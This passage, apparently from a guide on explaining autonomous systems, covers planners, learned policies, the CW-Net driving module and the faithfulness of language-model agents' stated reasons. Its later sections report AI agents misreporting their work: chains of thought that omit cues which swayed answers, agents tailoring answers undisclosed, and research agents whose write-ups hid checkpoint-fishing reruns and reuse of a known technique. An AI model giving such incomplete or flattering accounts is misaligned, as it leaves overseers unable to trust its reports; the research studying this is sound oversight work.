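The clearest result was for trust, where the median rating on a five-point scale was 3.5 for the robot with contrastive explanations and 3.0 with full ones, and 3.67 and 3.17 for the drone. But when participants saw both kinds of explanation side by side, they preferred the contrastive one in two scenarios, the full one in two others, and neither clearly in the remaining two. The two groups gave their explanations similar ratings for quality and level of detail. People who received contrastive explanations felt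 they understood the system better in only one of six scenarios (p = 0.04), which could easily be chance given six tests. In two scenarios, they were also more confident that the system had done the right thing.

Neither kind of explanation produced significantly more trust than no explanation. In two scenarios, people who read a full explanation were less confident that the system had acted correctly than people who read none. Winikoff suspects that the full explanations were too long or too complex. A list of reasons may also give people something to disagree with. Both systems were behaving properly, so lower confidence counts as a failure here. It might have been the right response to a faulty system, but the study did not include one. The study also measured how well people felt they understood the systems, not whether they could predict what the systems would do.

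One scenario shows how a contrastive answer can go wrong. The software compared flipping a pancake with a spatula to throwing it in the air. The pancake was ready to flip in either case, so the answer left that fact out. Participants preferred the full explanation, probably because throwing the pancake had never occurred to them. Winikoff advises letting the user name the alternative.

### Planners: forcing the expected plan

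A planner searches for a sequence of actions that leads from the present situation to a goal, using a model of what each action requires and changes. Its users mostly ask contrastive questions, which are about why it produced this plan rather than another. Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, showed 15 people three animated plans and collected 168 questions, of which 157 were "why" questions. People asked 75 times why the plan included a certain action at all, and 35 times why it used one action instead of another at a given point. About 90% of the questions were contrastive.

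The researchers focused on people who know the planning model well, and newcomers may ask different questions. When engineers introduced automated planning to control drilling, users at first asked mostly how the model worked. They began asking about particular actions once they understood and trusted it.

To answer a contrastive question, Krarup and colleagues have the planner solve the problem again with the user's expectation added as a rule:

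1. The user asks, for example, "why does the robot go through waypoint 5?"
2. The software turns the question into a constraint φ, here "the robot does not go from waypoint 4 to waypoint 5".
3. It adds φ to the original planning model Π. Any plan for the restricted model is also a valid plan for Π, but one that satisfies φ.
4. The same planner solves the restricted model, and the user compares the two plans.

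*Towards Explainable AI Planning as a Service* (2019) specifies that the comparison between the original plan and the new one should show which actions were kept, removed or added, and the difference in cost. The software also checks the new plan against the original model, so the user knows it would work.

Krarup and colleagues illustrate this with a small warehouse whose six waypoints form a ring. A robot called Jerry must take a pallet from waypoint 3 to waypoint 6. The planner sends it through waypoints 4 and 5, which takes 5 + 1 + 3 = 9 units of time. If the user forbids the step from 4 to 5, Jerry must go the other way, through waypoints 2 and 1, which takes 8 + 4 + 4 = 16. The planner might avoid the detour by giving the pallet to the second robot, Tom, but that would disrupt Tom's schedule. The original plan, at about 20 units for both robots, was already the fastest possible, so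 the user can learn how much longer the alternative would take but cannot find a faster plan.

Planners often return a plan that is valid but not necessarily the best, so the user's suggestion may be better. The user can also keep adding constraints, go back to an earlier version, or reject all the planner's proposals because the planner lacks information that the user has.

Sometimes the planner finds no plan that satisfies the new constraint. If a passenger asks why the taxi didn't use the bridge, the planner might find that the bridge adds four minutes, or it might find no route over the bridge. In the second case, an engineer can relax the other rules one at a time to look for the one responsible, and might find that the bridge lies outside the mapped district. However, a failed search doesn't prove that no plan exists, because planners also fail when they run out of time or memory.

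The travel times in the comparison come from the same model that produced the original plan, so if the map has a wrong time for the bridge, the plan and its defence will both be wrong in the same way. The comparison also does not describe how the planner made its decision. The search may never have considered the bridge, and the software worked out the four minutes only after the passenger asked. In ISO/IEC's terms, the comparison is a justification rather than a rationale. A justification may be enough for a user deciding whether to accept a plan, but an engineer trying to find out why the search missed a better route will need to examine the search itself.

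### Learned policies: what would have changed the choice

A policy learned by trial and reward has no list of plans and usually no explicit model of the world. To explain an action, an engineer can change the situation and see whether the policy chooses differently. A counterfactual state is a situation similar to the real one in which the policy would have taken another action. For the taxi's braking, it might be the same street without the shadow.

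*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) found only five works that explain a choice by showing a situation in which the system would have chosen differently. Feature attribution, which scores each input by its influence on the choice, is much more common. One difficulty is producing situations that make sense. In the video game Ms. Pac-Man, an early method explained why the policy moved right by generating a screen on which it would have moved left, but Ms. Pac-Man was missing from the screen.

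*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic, 2026) compares four methods on a simulation of New York's bike-sharing scheme. The policy moves bikes among five stations to prevent shortages, and each situation consists of 38 features, such as the number of bikes at a station and the weather. The researchers picked 100 situations in which the choice of action mattered most. GANterfactual-RL trains a neural network on recorded situations to generate new ones. The other three methods, all versions of RACCER, search through situations that the simulator can reach, either forward from the present or, in the Rewind version, from an earlier point.

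| Method | Time per explanation | Plausible situations | Features changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GANterfactual-RL | Under a millisecond, after more than half a day of training | 82% | 69% |
| RACCER, tree search | 191 seconds | 100% | 31% |
| RACCER-Advance | 35 seconds | 100% | 57% |
| RACCER-Rewind | 71 seconds | 100% | 59% |

Gajcin and colleagues counted a situation as plausible if it broke none of three basic rules, for example that a station cannot hold more bikes than its capacity. Nearly a fifth of the generated situations broke at least one rule. The situations found by search passed because the simulator never produces impossible situations. But even the tree search changed about 31% of the features, or roughly twelve of the 38, and an operator learns little from being told that the policy would have acted differently if twelve things had been different. The methods also accepted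 any change of action, so they did not explain why the policy hadn't taken a particular action the operator had in mind. Gajcin and colleagues did not test the explanations on users. Saulières counted user studies in only 55 of 238 papers in this field.

Another approach compares the expected returns of two actions. In reinforcement learning, the Q-value of an action is the expected return if the system takes that action now and follows its policy afterwards. If engineers divide the reward into parts with plain names, they can divide the Q-value in the same way. If the taxi's values for braking hard are 8 for safety, −3 for comfort and −1 for progress, the total is 4. If its values for driving on are 2, 0 and 1, the total is 3. The taxi braked because the expected gain of 6 in safety outweighed the expected losses of 3 in comfort and 2 in progress. Saulières found eight works that use this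 principle, including one that explains a robot's choice of speed when working beside a person. The explanation is easy to read, but it is based only on expected returns, which can be wrong. If the detector has reported a phantom obstacle, the safety value for braking will be high for no good reason.

### Causal models of a policy's behaviour

A causal model represents which things affect which others, so a user can ask what would happen if something changed. *CausalXRL* (Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller, 2026) builds such models from recordings of a trained policy. Its main example is MicroRTS, a simple strategy game in which two sides gather resources, build barracks and produce several types of fighting unit.

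Experts first choose variables that people can understand, such as the number of "ranged" units on each side. The software then takes the variables in pairs and estimates how much a change in one affects the other when the rest stay the same. In symbols, the effect is

E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x],

where Y(1) is the outcome with the change, Y(0) is the outcome without it, and x stands for the values of the other variables. If the middle 95% of the estimates lie entirely above or entirely below zero, the software draws an arrow between the two variables. A general graph covers all the recorded games, and a local one shows the strength of each effect at a particular moment. In one game the arrows led from the blue side's barracks to its ranged units, and from those to fewer "heavy" units on the red side. An analyst could read this as the policy's strategy. A few moves later, a blue ranged unit did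 destroy a red heavy unit.

The accuracy of the arrows depends on the choice of variables. If an unrecorded factor influences both barracks and ranged units, the software may draw an arrow between them where there is no effect. Zhang and colleagues therefore added the time elapsed in the game as a variable, since many things increase together as a game goes on.

Zhang and colleagues also checked how well the local models predicted the policy's actions. Accuracy was 91% for balancing a pole on a cart, 89% for landing a spacecraft, 90% for a two-player version of Pong and 86% for a reduced version of MicroRTS. An ordinary decision tree scored higher on the pole task (94%) but lower on MicroRTS (80%). The researchers describe their models as surrogates for the policy's behaviour that do not recover its internal reasoning. In a small study, which they call exploratory, eight experienced players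 of strategy games tried to predict what would happen next. They got all eight predictions right with the causal model and four of eight without it. One player at first mistook two arrows describing a trade-off for a contradiction.

### Turning a habit into a number

Rachum and colleagues use a behaviour measure, m(π), to express the complaint "why does it keep doing this?" as a number. None of the methods above is designed for that complaint. Such a measure can also be contrastive, subtracting the probability of an action in one situation from its probability in another.

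For the taxi, an engineer might take two stretches of clear road and record each of them once with a shadow and once without. Suppose the policy's probability of braking hard is 0.60 and 0.50 with the shadow, and 0.02 and 0.04 without it. The average over all four is

m(π) = (0.60 + 0.50 + 0.02 + 0.04) / 4 = 0.29,

which confirms the complaint but does not explain it. The contrastive measure is

(0.60 + 0.50) / 2 − (0.02 + 0.04) / 2 = 0.55 − 0.03 = 0.52.

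Since the road is the same in each pair, the shadow accounts for the difference. The engineer can now ask why a shadow raises the probability of hard braking by 52 percentage points.

Rachum and colleagues suggest how existing methods could help with this, including one that looks for the training experiences responsible. Each experience pushed the network's parameters in some direction, and the engineer can calculate which direction would raise m. The experiences whose push most closely matches that direction contributed most to the habit. If many of them are near-collisions with dark cars, the engineer has a hypothesis to test by retraining. However, the calculation covers only one round of training at a time, so it misses cases in which an early experience changed what the policy encountered later.

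Another method searches for the smallest change to the policy that would break the habit. It looks for a new policy π′ that minimises

|m(π′) − m*| + k · D(π, π′),

where m* is the target, say 0.05, D measures how much the two policies' choices differ, and k sets how much that difference counts. If π′ brakes less for shadows but just as much for real obstacles, a narrow correction may be enough. If it also brakes less for real obstacles, the policy may not be distinguishing well between the two.

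Rachum and colleagues did not carry out either adaptation, but they measured a habit during training. Their simulated car learned to drive on a four-lane highway, with a penalty for collisions and rewards for speed and for keeping right. It first learned to avoid crashes by slowing down and staying in the right-hand lane. Later it sped up and crashed more often, because the reward for extra speed outweighed the penalties for the extra crashes. The researchers measured the habit by averaging the probability of a dangerous action over six situations in which that action had led to a crash within two time steps.

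More complicated behaviours are harder to measure. To overtake, a car must change lane, accelerate and return, and one policy may start this 20 metres behind the other car while another starts at 10. A measure designed around the first policy would wrongly show that the second seldom overtakes. Policies can also behave arbitrarily in situations they never reach, so a measure that includes those situations may count behaviour that never occurs on the road.

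### The Concept-Wrapper Network

The methods above leave the policy unchanged. In 2026, researchers at MIT and the robotaxi company Motional published a different approach in *Nature*. Engineers insert their module, the Concept-Wrapper Network (CW-Net), into the middle of a neural network that plans a car's movements. According to the MIT News article *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*, CW-Net converts the planner's internal summary of a scene into scores for concepts such as "approaching stopped vehicle" and "close to cyclist". The last part of the planner then has to use these scores to plan the car's path.

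In outline, the design is a chain of three functions:

y = k(g(f(x))).

Here x is the sensor data, f is the part of the original planner that summarises the scene, g is the new module that turns the summary into concept scores, and k chooses the trajectory y. The dashboard shows the output of g while the car drives. The researchers trained the module on 130 million labelled driving scenes and also trained it to imitate the original planner's decisions, so that the car would drive as well as before. In *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car*, Tomov (2026), who works for Motional and is one of the study's senior authors, reports that driving performance differed by less than 1%.

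The team tried the system on a real car with a safety driver. The car once stopped repeatedly near a traffic cone, and the driver assumed the cone was the reason. The researchers removed the cone and the car still stopped, so the driver's explanation was wrong. The display showed that the planner was responding to a stopped vehicle that did not exist, which the researchers could not have learned just by removing the cone.

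In another case, the car reliably stopped for a cyclist, and the driver assumed that the planner had taken the cyclist into account. The display indicated that it had not, so the driver became more careful around the cyclist. This caution was justified because the planner had chosen a trajectory that would have led to a collision, and a separate emergency system had stopped the car.

The researchers also ran larger online studies in which people without special training watched real driving situations from Las Vegas. MIT News reports that the explanations significantly improved participants' ability to predict what the car would do. Measuring prediction is a better test than asking people whether they felt they understood, although a statistically significant improvement can still be small.

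### How faithful are the concepts?

Tomov calls the explanations "causally faithful" because the planner acts on the concepts and the software does not add them afterwards. This is an advantage over a surrogate model. If k receives only the concept scores, the trajectory can depend only on those scores. An engineer can test the claim by setting the score for "approaching stopped vehicle" to zero and checking whether the car still plans to stop.

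But a score can influence the car without measuring what its label describes. Because scores are numbers rather than yes-or-no answers, they can carry extra information. A score of 0.71 for "close to cyclist" might lead to a slightly different trajectory than 0.74, and the difference between the scores might reflect the curve of the road rather than anything about cyclists. Researchers call this concept leakage. Training a module to imitate an existing planner could encourage leakage, because any information that helps reproduce the planner's decisions improves the imitation, even if it is unrelated to the label. The driver would then see a score that did affect the car, but its label would only partly describe what it represents.

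The labels can also be wrong about the road. The Rundown AI's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars* notes that the study's validation found errors in how the module classified concepts. In the traffic cone case, the driver needed to see the error because the planner was acting on it. But such an error will mislead a passenger who takes the display for a description of the street.

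The display explains the planner with the module inserted, which differs slightly from the original. The engineers trained the modified planner to behave like the original, but even if the two perform similarly, they may make different decisions in an unusual situation, or the same decision for different reasons. If the company sells cars with the original planner, it will need to check that what it learned from the modified one also applies to the original.

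In the cyclist case, the planner did not stop the car, so explaining the planner's behavior could not reveal what did. The display showed that the cyclist was not influencing the planner, but according to Tomov, only later analysis established that the backup system had braked. The warning was incomplete but still valuable to the driver. An investigator asking why the car stopped would also need records from the backup system.

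The Rundown AI also reports that CW-Net's project page describes it as a proof of concept, tested in a limited number of scenarios and with one type of planner. Drivers needed time to interpret the probabilities on the display, a serious drawback when they may have only a second or two to act.

### Should the system have been readable from the start?

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that for high-stakes decisions, people should use models that are interpretable by design instead of trying to explain black boxes. She reasoned that a post-hoc explanation that matched the black box perfectly would itself be a readable model that worked just as well, so nobody would need the black box. Any other explanation is sometimes wrong, and the user cannot tell when. The causal model of MicroRTS, for example, mispredicted about one action in seven.

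Rudin also rejected the belief behind DARPA's programme that interpretable models must be less accurate. When the data consist of meaningful features, such as a person's age and number of previous convictions, simple models often perform about as well as complicated ones. She proposed that, for certain high-stakes decisions, no one should deploy a black box if an interpretable model performs equally well.

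Cars and robots work with camera images, not tables of convictions, so even a readable rule such as "brake if an obstacle is closer than 20 metres" depends on something that can recognise an obstacle, which today is usually a neural network. Rudin argued that networks for images can be made more interpretable too, for example by comparing parts of a new image with stored examples. Researchers have also developed readable policies. Saulières counted 54 works that learn one directly, as rules, decision trees, equations or short programs, and 34 that fit a readable copy to an opaque policy. Many of these were tried on games and simulations, so it is still unclear what would work in traffic.

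Rudin's dilemma also applies less well to explanations that are not copies of the model. To check a counterfactual state, an engineer runs the actual policy on the altered situation and sees what it does. The result is true of that policy, though only for that situation. The same goes for rerunning a planner with an extra constraint. Such answers can be unhelpful or incomplete, but they do not describe a different model.

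A system can be readable and still be hard to understand. A decision tree with ten thousand branches is readable in principle but too large to follow in practice. A BDI agent is about as open to inspection as an autonomous system can be, yet in Winikoff's study, giving people the agent's full reasons sometimes left them less confident in correct behaviour than giving them none.

An unfaithful explanation matters more when the listener can't test it before acting. An engineer can treat a surrogate model's answer as a hypothesis, replay the drive and discard the answer if the replay contradicts it. A safety driver deciding whether to take the wheel has no time to do this, so Rudin's argument applies most strongly to explanations that people must act on immediately.

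## Judging the reasons a language-model agent gives for its own actions

A language-model agent works in a loop. The model reads its instructions and everything that has happened so far, writes a request to use a tool (such as a web search or a file command), reads the result and continues. If a user asks "why did you do that?", the same model writes the reply. Unlike a BDI agent's Explainer, which can only report the beliefs and plans it stored, a language model can always produce an answer. It generates a likely continuation of the conversation, and a why-question is likely to be followed by a reason, so the reply will usually be fluent and relevant whether or not it is correct about the cause.

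*Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) notes that people find such self-explanations convincing, even though nobody has a list of the model's true reasons to check them against. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) adds that the same model can give a different output and a different explanation when it runs again on the same input. If an agent says in one reply that it deleted a file to tidy up, and in the next that it was following an instruction, at least one of the replies is wrong or incomplete.

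As with the taxi, the cause of an agent's action may also be several steps earlier. Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026) note in *From Features to Actions* that most explanation methods relate one input to one output. But an agent may delete the wrong file at step 30 because of a search result it read at step 4.

### Reasoning before the action, accounts after it

Many current models write a chain of thought, which is working written before the answer or action. A model generates text piece by piece, using what it has already written as input, so the chain of thought can influence what the agent does next. An account written after the action cannot have influenced it, and the model bases that account on the conversation, which an outsider could also read.

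However, a chain of thought that comes before an action may not have caused it. *Verify Before You Commit* (2026) warns that an agent's plans and its rationales for using tools may be plausible justifications that did not determine the outcome. For example, an agent booking a flight might compare three fares and then choose the airline it would have chosen without the comparison.

### Changing one input

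Researchers usually test faithfulness by adding a cue, a piece of information that could sway the model, and checking whether the stated reasons mention it. In a simple case from *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), a model judges whether the writer of an online forum post behaved badly. It then judges the same post with one added sentence, which begins "An expert thinks the author is not in the wrong". If the verdict changes to match the expert's, the added sentence probably caused the change, and a faithful account should mention it.

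Suppose a company applies this test to an agent that shortlists job applicants. It takes 400 applications that the agent rejected and adds a note to each saying that the applicant is a friend of the director. The agent now shortlists 100 of them. It mentions the friendship in its stated reasons for 60 of these applicants. For the other 40, it cites experience and qualifications, which were the same in both runs. The faithfulness rate is therefore 60%.

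The company should also work out how often the note had an undisclosed effect, which is in 40 of the 400 applications, or 10%. Undisclosed effects can be rare even when the faithfulness rate is low. If the note had changed only five decisions and the agent had mentioned it in none of them, the faithfulness rate would be 0%, but the note would have had an undisclosed effect on just over 1% of applications.

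Chance affects both figures. Suppose the company reruns the 400 original applications without the note, and the agent shortlists 20 of them anyway. About 20 of the 100 changes probably had nothing to do with the friendship. If none of the agent's accounts of those 20 mentioned the friendship, the faithfulness rate for the remaining cases is 60/80, or 75%. Running each version several times allows such corrections.

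### What the tests have found

In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran this kind of test for *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, adding six kinds of cue to multiple-choice questions. When a cue changed the answer, the chain of thought mentioned it 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1, according to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026). Chains that left out the cue tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so a long, detailed chain can still be incomplete. When training led a model to exploit cues for reward, fewer than 2% of its chains mentioned them.

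Earlier that year, Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, reported a more encouraging result. DeepSeek-R1 described the cue's influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without the same reasoning training.

Young extended the Anthropic test to 12 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Each model answered 498 questions without a cue and then with each of six cues pointing to a wrong answer. The cues changed 10,276 answers, and the chain of thought acknowledged them in 69.7% of those cases. Rates for individual models ran from 39.7% to 89.9%, with little relation to size. The kind of cue also mattered:

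| Cue | Changed answers whose reasoning acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question lists this answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 79.4% |

A faithfulness rate is hard to interpret without a description of the test. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in this study but 39% and 59% in two others. Young attributes the difference from Anthropic's figure to more explicit cues, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement. The rate also depends on the scoring method. A method that began with a keyword search counted the professor cue as acknowledged 97.3% of the time. The 53.9% in the table comes from a language-model judge that checked whether the reasoning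 depended on the professor's view. The results can differ because a model can mention the professor and then attribute its answer to something else.

Users who see only the final answer are much less likely to see the cue mentioned. In a rougher keyword count, about 87.5% of the chains of thought mentioned it, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young interprets this as suppression, but the models only had to choose among four options, so many answers may have omitted the cue because they were short.

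These experiments put the cue in the question, but agents get much of their information through tools. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) compared cues in the user's message with the same text in a tool result. The cues revealed a user's preferences, for example political ones, before the model gave its view on a question such as a county vote on resettling refugees. Some cues summarised the preference, while others were raw material, such as emails, from which the model had to infer it.

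Gema and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models, including the 1.6-trillion-parameter DeepSeek V4 Pro. They gave each model a cue about a preference, either in the user's message or in a tool result, and the preference was either stated or implied. Roughly half of the answers followed the preference in each condition. For all 15 models, the reasoning less often included a decision to tailor the answer when the cue came through a tool, and less often when the preference was only implied. Among all cases with a cue, the share with undisclosed tailoring was 3 to 21 percentage points higher for tool results than for user messages. Tests that put the cue in the user's message may therefore overstate how much an agent will disclose about its sources. However, the researchers wrote the tool call themselves and did not test the leading closed models.

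Telling the model to attribute its information to sources did not reliably help. The instruction narrowed the gap in undisclosed tailoring between tool results and user messages for seven models and widened it for four. In four of the seven, the gap narrowed mainly because undisclosed tailoring became more common for user messages.

Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted cues. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for contradictions in answers to ordinary questions. A model might answer yes to both "Is A larger than B?" and "Is B larger than A?", giving a different argument each time. Models trained to reason also did this, but less often.

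### When the reasoning does the work

Stated reasoning is most informative when the agent could not do the task without it. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) tested agents that had to move files according to whether each was locked. In some runs a file's lock status had changed since the agent first read about it, so the agent had to work out the current status. The researchers paired histories that differed only in the file's initial status, then gave the agent in one history the reasoning it had written for the other.

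With its own reasoning, one model moved 37 unlocked files and 4 locked ones. With the swapped reasoning, it moved 4 unlocked files and 39 locked ones. The action followed the written reasoning even when the history contradicted it. Without any reasoning, the model mostly got the task wrong, moving 4 unlocked files and 17 locked ones. An engineer investigating why such an agent moved a locked file therefore has a good chance of finding the mistake in its chain of thought. However, a cue can influence the reasoning without appearing in it.

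Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, separates two possible failures: an agent's stated decision may not follow from its reasons, and its action may not match its stated decision. Wang had language models play poker and state their decision on a labelled line before acting. The action contradicted that line in only 0.7% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.4% for DeepSeek-Reasoner and 1.8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

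The link from reasons to decision was weaker. In one hand, Claude Haiku 4.5 estimated a 42% chance of winning and calculated that it needed 16.7% to justify staying in. It restated its rule to raise if its chance exceeded that threshold by more than five points, but then called, citing the hand's "marginal strength". Haiku broke its stated rule in 218 of 1,928 decisions, and 99.5% of these errors were on the cautious side. Random arithmetic slips would have gone both ways, so a tendency towards caution that was not in the rule probably affected the decisions. In a further run, an instruction to apply the rule mechanically cut such errors from 13.9% of decisions to 6.8%.

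Wang also found that careless measurement can make agents look unfaithful. When software inferred Haiku's decisions from ordinary prose, the apparent rate of mismatch between its stated decisions and its actions rose from 0.7% to 26.4%. The prose often discussed several options, and the software picked the wrong one.

Even short explanations carry some information. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tested whether other models could better predict a model's answers to related questions when they saw its explanation of an earlier answer. Explanations from the best models corrected about a third of the predictions that were wrong without them, and those from the weakest corrected about a ninth.

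### An account and its record

The longer a task, the more an account of it has to leave out, and the omissions can change the meaning of the rest. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which the research group Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 GPU-hours each and asked them to invent a training technique comparable to a recent human one they had not seen. Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain after an adjustment for the method's slower training, while Fable 5's method produced no improvement.

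The agents' write-ups made their work look better than it was. Both agents had repeated nearly identical training runs, which gives a useless method more chances to get a good score by luck. Fable 5's transcript describes these reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned them only briefly and only for some of the results, and Sol's did not mention them at all. Both write-ups described the new methods in detail, although the methods had little effect, and barely acknowledged the existing work that the methods were based on.

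A newer model, GPT-6 Astra, scored higher by partly rebuilding the human technique, which was probably in its training data. It did not mention the technique in its account, but the record shows it had searched the project's code for the technique's name.

Owen and Bye judge that the write-ups were not directly untrue. A reader who checked each sentence might therefore have found little to correct, and would have needed the transcripts to see what was missing. It is unclear whether the agents were cheating or confused. A few runs on one task cannot show how often agents overstate their results, but they show that an account can be misleading even when each statement in it is accurate.

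### Can a model observe its own workings?

A model's after-the-fact account of its action would deserve more trust if the model could observe the process that produced the action. Philosophers use the term "privileged access" for a way of knowing one's own mental states that other people lack. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger, which people can feel without watching their own behaviour. A language model with privileged access would draw on internal information that an outsider with the same text does not have.

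One way to test whether a model can draw on its own internal states is to train it and a second model on the same data about its behaviour. If the first model then predicts its own behaviour better than the second does, it may have drawn on something internal. The results conflict. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Binder and colleagues found such an advantage. In another study, models' statements about whether sentences were grammatical matched their own internal probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities. *In-Context Neurofeedback* describes another negative result, in which a model could estimate its own sampling temperature (the setting that controls how random its output is), but another model reading the same text did equally well.

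In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) trained two small models to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their own behaviour and each other's. Each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) offers contrary evidence. Models trained to explain themselves on a fixed set of examples gave explanations that kept up with later changes in their behaviour that the examples did not cover.

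*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) raises an objection to some of the positive results. A model may be better than other models at describing its own activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, only because they are already in its internal format. In that case the ability may not count as introspection, but a user would still benefit from the more accurate report.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) tested self-observation more directly in Claude Opus 4.1. The researchers recorded the model's activations for text in capital letters, subtracted those for a control text, and added the difference to its activations in an unrelated conversation. They then asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected such injections about 20% of the time, with almost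 no false alarms. Other researchers raised detection to as much as 95.5% by further training a model for the task.

Under the criteria in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026), an introspective report must be accurate, depend on the internal state it describes, arise from a representation of that state, and not be inferred from the model's earlier output. An agent's explanation of why it deleted a file could easily fail the last condition, because the agent can reread the conversation and guess. Detecting an injected concept is also simpler than working out which line of a long conversation led to an action.

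### Checking the reasons against activations

Researchers can also examine a model's activations without asking the model about them. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026) found that the decision to use a tool passes through a pattern of activations. This provides evidence about the decision that doesn't depend on the agent's account, but it doesn't explain why the agent chose to use the tool.

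A natural language autoencoder uses one model to describe an activation in words and a second to reconstruct the activation from that description. Training rewards descriptions that make the reconstruction accurate. In one case, a model received a wrong result from a calculator, ignored it without saying so and reported the right answer. The descriptions suggested that the model had already worked out the answer while reading the problem. However, Karvonen and colleagues found that Claude Opus could guess this cause from an account of the behaviour alone.

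The descriptions can also be false. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) notes that they make incorrect claims about the text the model was reading, and that training does not reduce the rate of these errors. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026), training made the descriptions more useful for predicting behaviour but also added more unsupported details. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, extended the method to use activations from several places in the model and to make fewer false claims. The extended version was also better at tasks such as detecting that a cue had misled a model, although long training could worsen its performance on some of them.

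*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Karvonen et al., 2026) reports a test of whether such tools help predict a model's behaviour. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.8 a transcript and a proposed change to the prompt, and asked whether the change would alter what the model did. Access to any of three activation-reading tools, including an autoencoder, did not improve Claude's predictions. The autoencoder's descriptions usually covered both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but they explicitly connected the two in only 0.6% of the cases where a connection existed. Activations can therefore give grounds for doubting a stated reason without revealing the real one. The same kinds of tools had helped in earlier studies, where researchers had deliberately trained an odd behaviour into the model.

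### What a user can check

The most useful check is to change the input and see whether the model's behavior changes as the explanation predicts, which requires no access to the model's internals. Karvonen and colleagues found that Gemma-3-27B misread a short program in 26 of 30 runs, claiming that randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 9 when the range is 2 to 11. The program's two inputs were named "max" and "min". When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only 1 of 30 runs. Attributing the mistake to the names is a good explanation because it predicted that result. An automated investigation with 5 to 15 such experiments cost about one or two dollars.

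A user can do the same on a smaller scale by running the task several times with and without the supposed reason. This is safe only if repeating the action does no harm, so an agent that sends payments or deletes files needs a test copy of its environment.

When a rerun is impossible, the user can compare the agent's account with the record of tool calls and results. If the agent reports that its code passed every test, the record should show which tests it ran, how many times, and how it handled any failures. If the provider shows the chain of thought, that is also worth reading because it may mention influences that the final answer leaves out. For repeated decisions, the user can require the inputs, the rule and the decision on separate labelled lines, as Wang did, and have ordinary software check that the decision follows.

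*Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) points out that a check can fail because the reasoning is too difficult for its reader to judge, even when the reasoning is faithful. Someone who cannot follow an agent's argument about a security flaw may still be able to confirm that the agent opened the file it claims to have read, but only an expert can judge the argument itself.

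An employer that has to explain a rejection under Article 86 should test the agent's account before passing it on to the applicant. If the agent cited a gap in employment, the employer can run the application twenty times with the gap and twenty times without it. If the agent rejects the applicant equally often in both sets, the gap did not decide the outcome by itself, and the employer needs to look for another reason.

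## Establishing when the behaviour can be trusted

To predict how an autonomous taxi will behave at the next junction, the safety driver needs to know how often it succeeds, in which conditions, and whether it can detect when it has left those conditions. A correct explanation of why the taxi braked does not provide this information. Each of the three needs its own evidence, because a taxi could complete nearly every trip in dry weather, fail on most trips in snow, and report the same high confidence in both.

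### Stating the operating domain

Engineers begin by writing down the conditions they designed the system for. The car industry calls these the operational design domain, a term from SAE International's standard on levels of driving automation. The taxi's domain might be the mapped streets of one district, at up to 50 km/h, in rain of up to 5 mm an hour and never in snow. The taxi or its operator must be able to measure each limit, so "no bad weather" is too vague. The statement should also specify what the taxi does when it reaches a limit, such as finishing the street it is on and parking. A language-model agent can have a domain too, such as refunds under $50 to customers who have an order number.

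A stated domain can leave out conditions that affect how the system behaves. The taxi that brakes for shadows does so within its stated domain, because nobody thought to list the angle of the sun. Conditions can also cause problems in combination. A taxi that copes with rain and roadworks separately may not cope with both at once, and ten conditions that can each be present or absent give 1,024 combinations.

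### Counting failures

Within the domain, the simplest evidence is a count of failures in trials. Suppose the taxi passes 300 independent trials without a failure. Its failure rate is probably not zero, but it is unlikely to be high. If the rate is p, the chance of passing all 300 trials is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives p = 0.0099, so the engineer can state with 95% confidence that the taxi fails in less than about 1% of such trials. For n trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound is approximately 3/n. A single failure in the 300 trials would raise the bound to about 1.6%.

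The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and that they resemble the taxi's future trips. Driving one street 300 times on the same afternoon is closer to one trial than to 300. The bound also applies only to the mix of conditions in the test. If 30 of the 300 trials took place in rain, the bound on the failure rate in rain is 9.5%. New software weakens the evidence, since the trials tested the old version. The engineer also cannot discard a bad series and start again, because a taxi that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing one series of 300, but a 22% chance of passing at least one of five.

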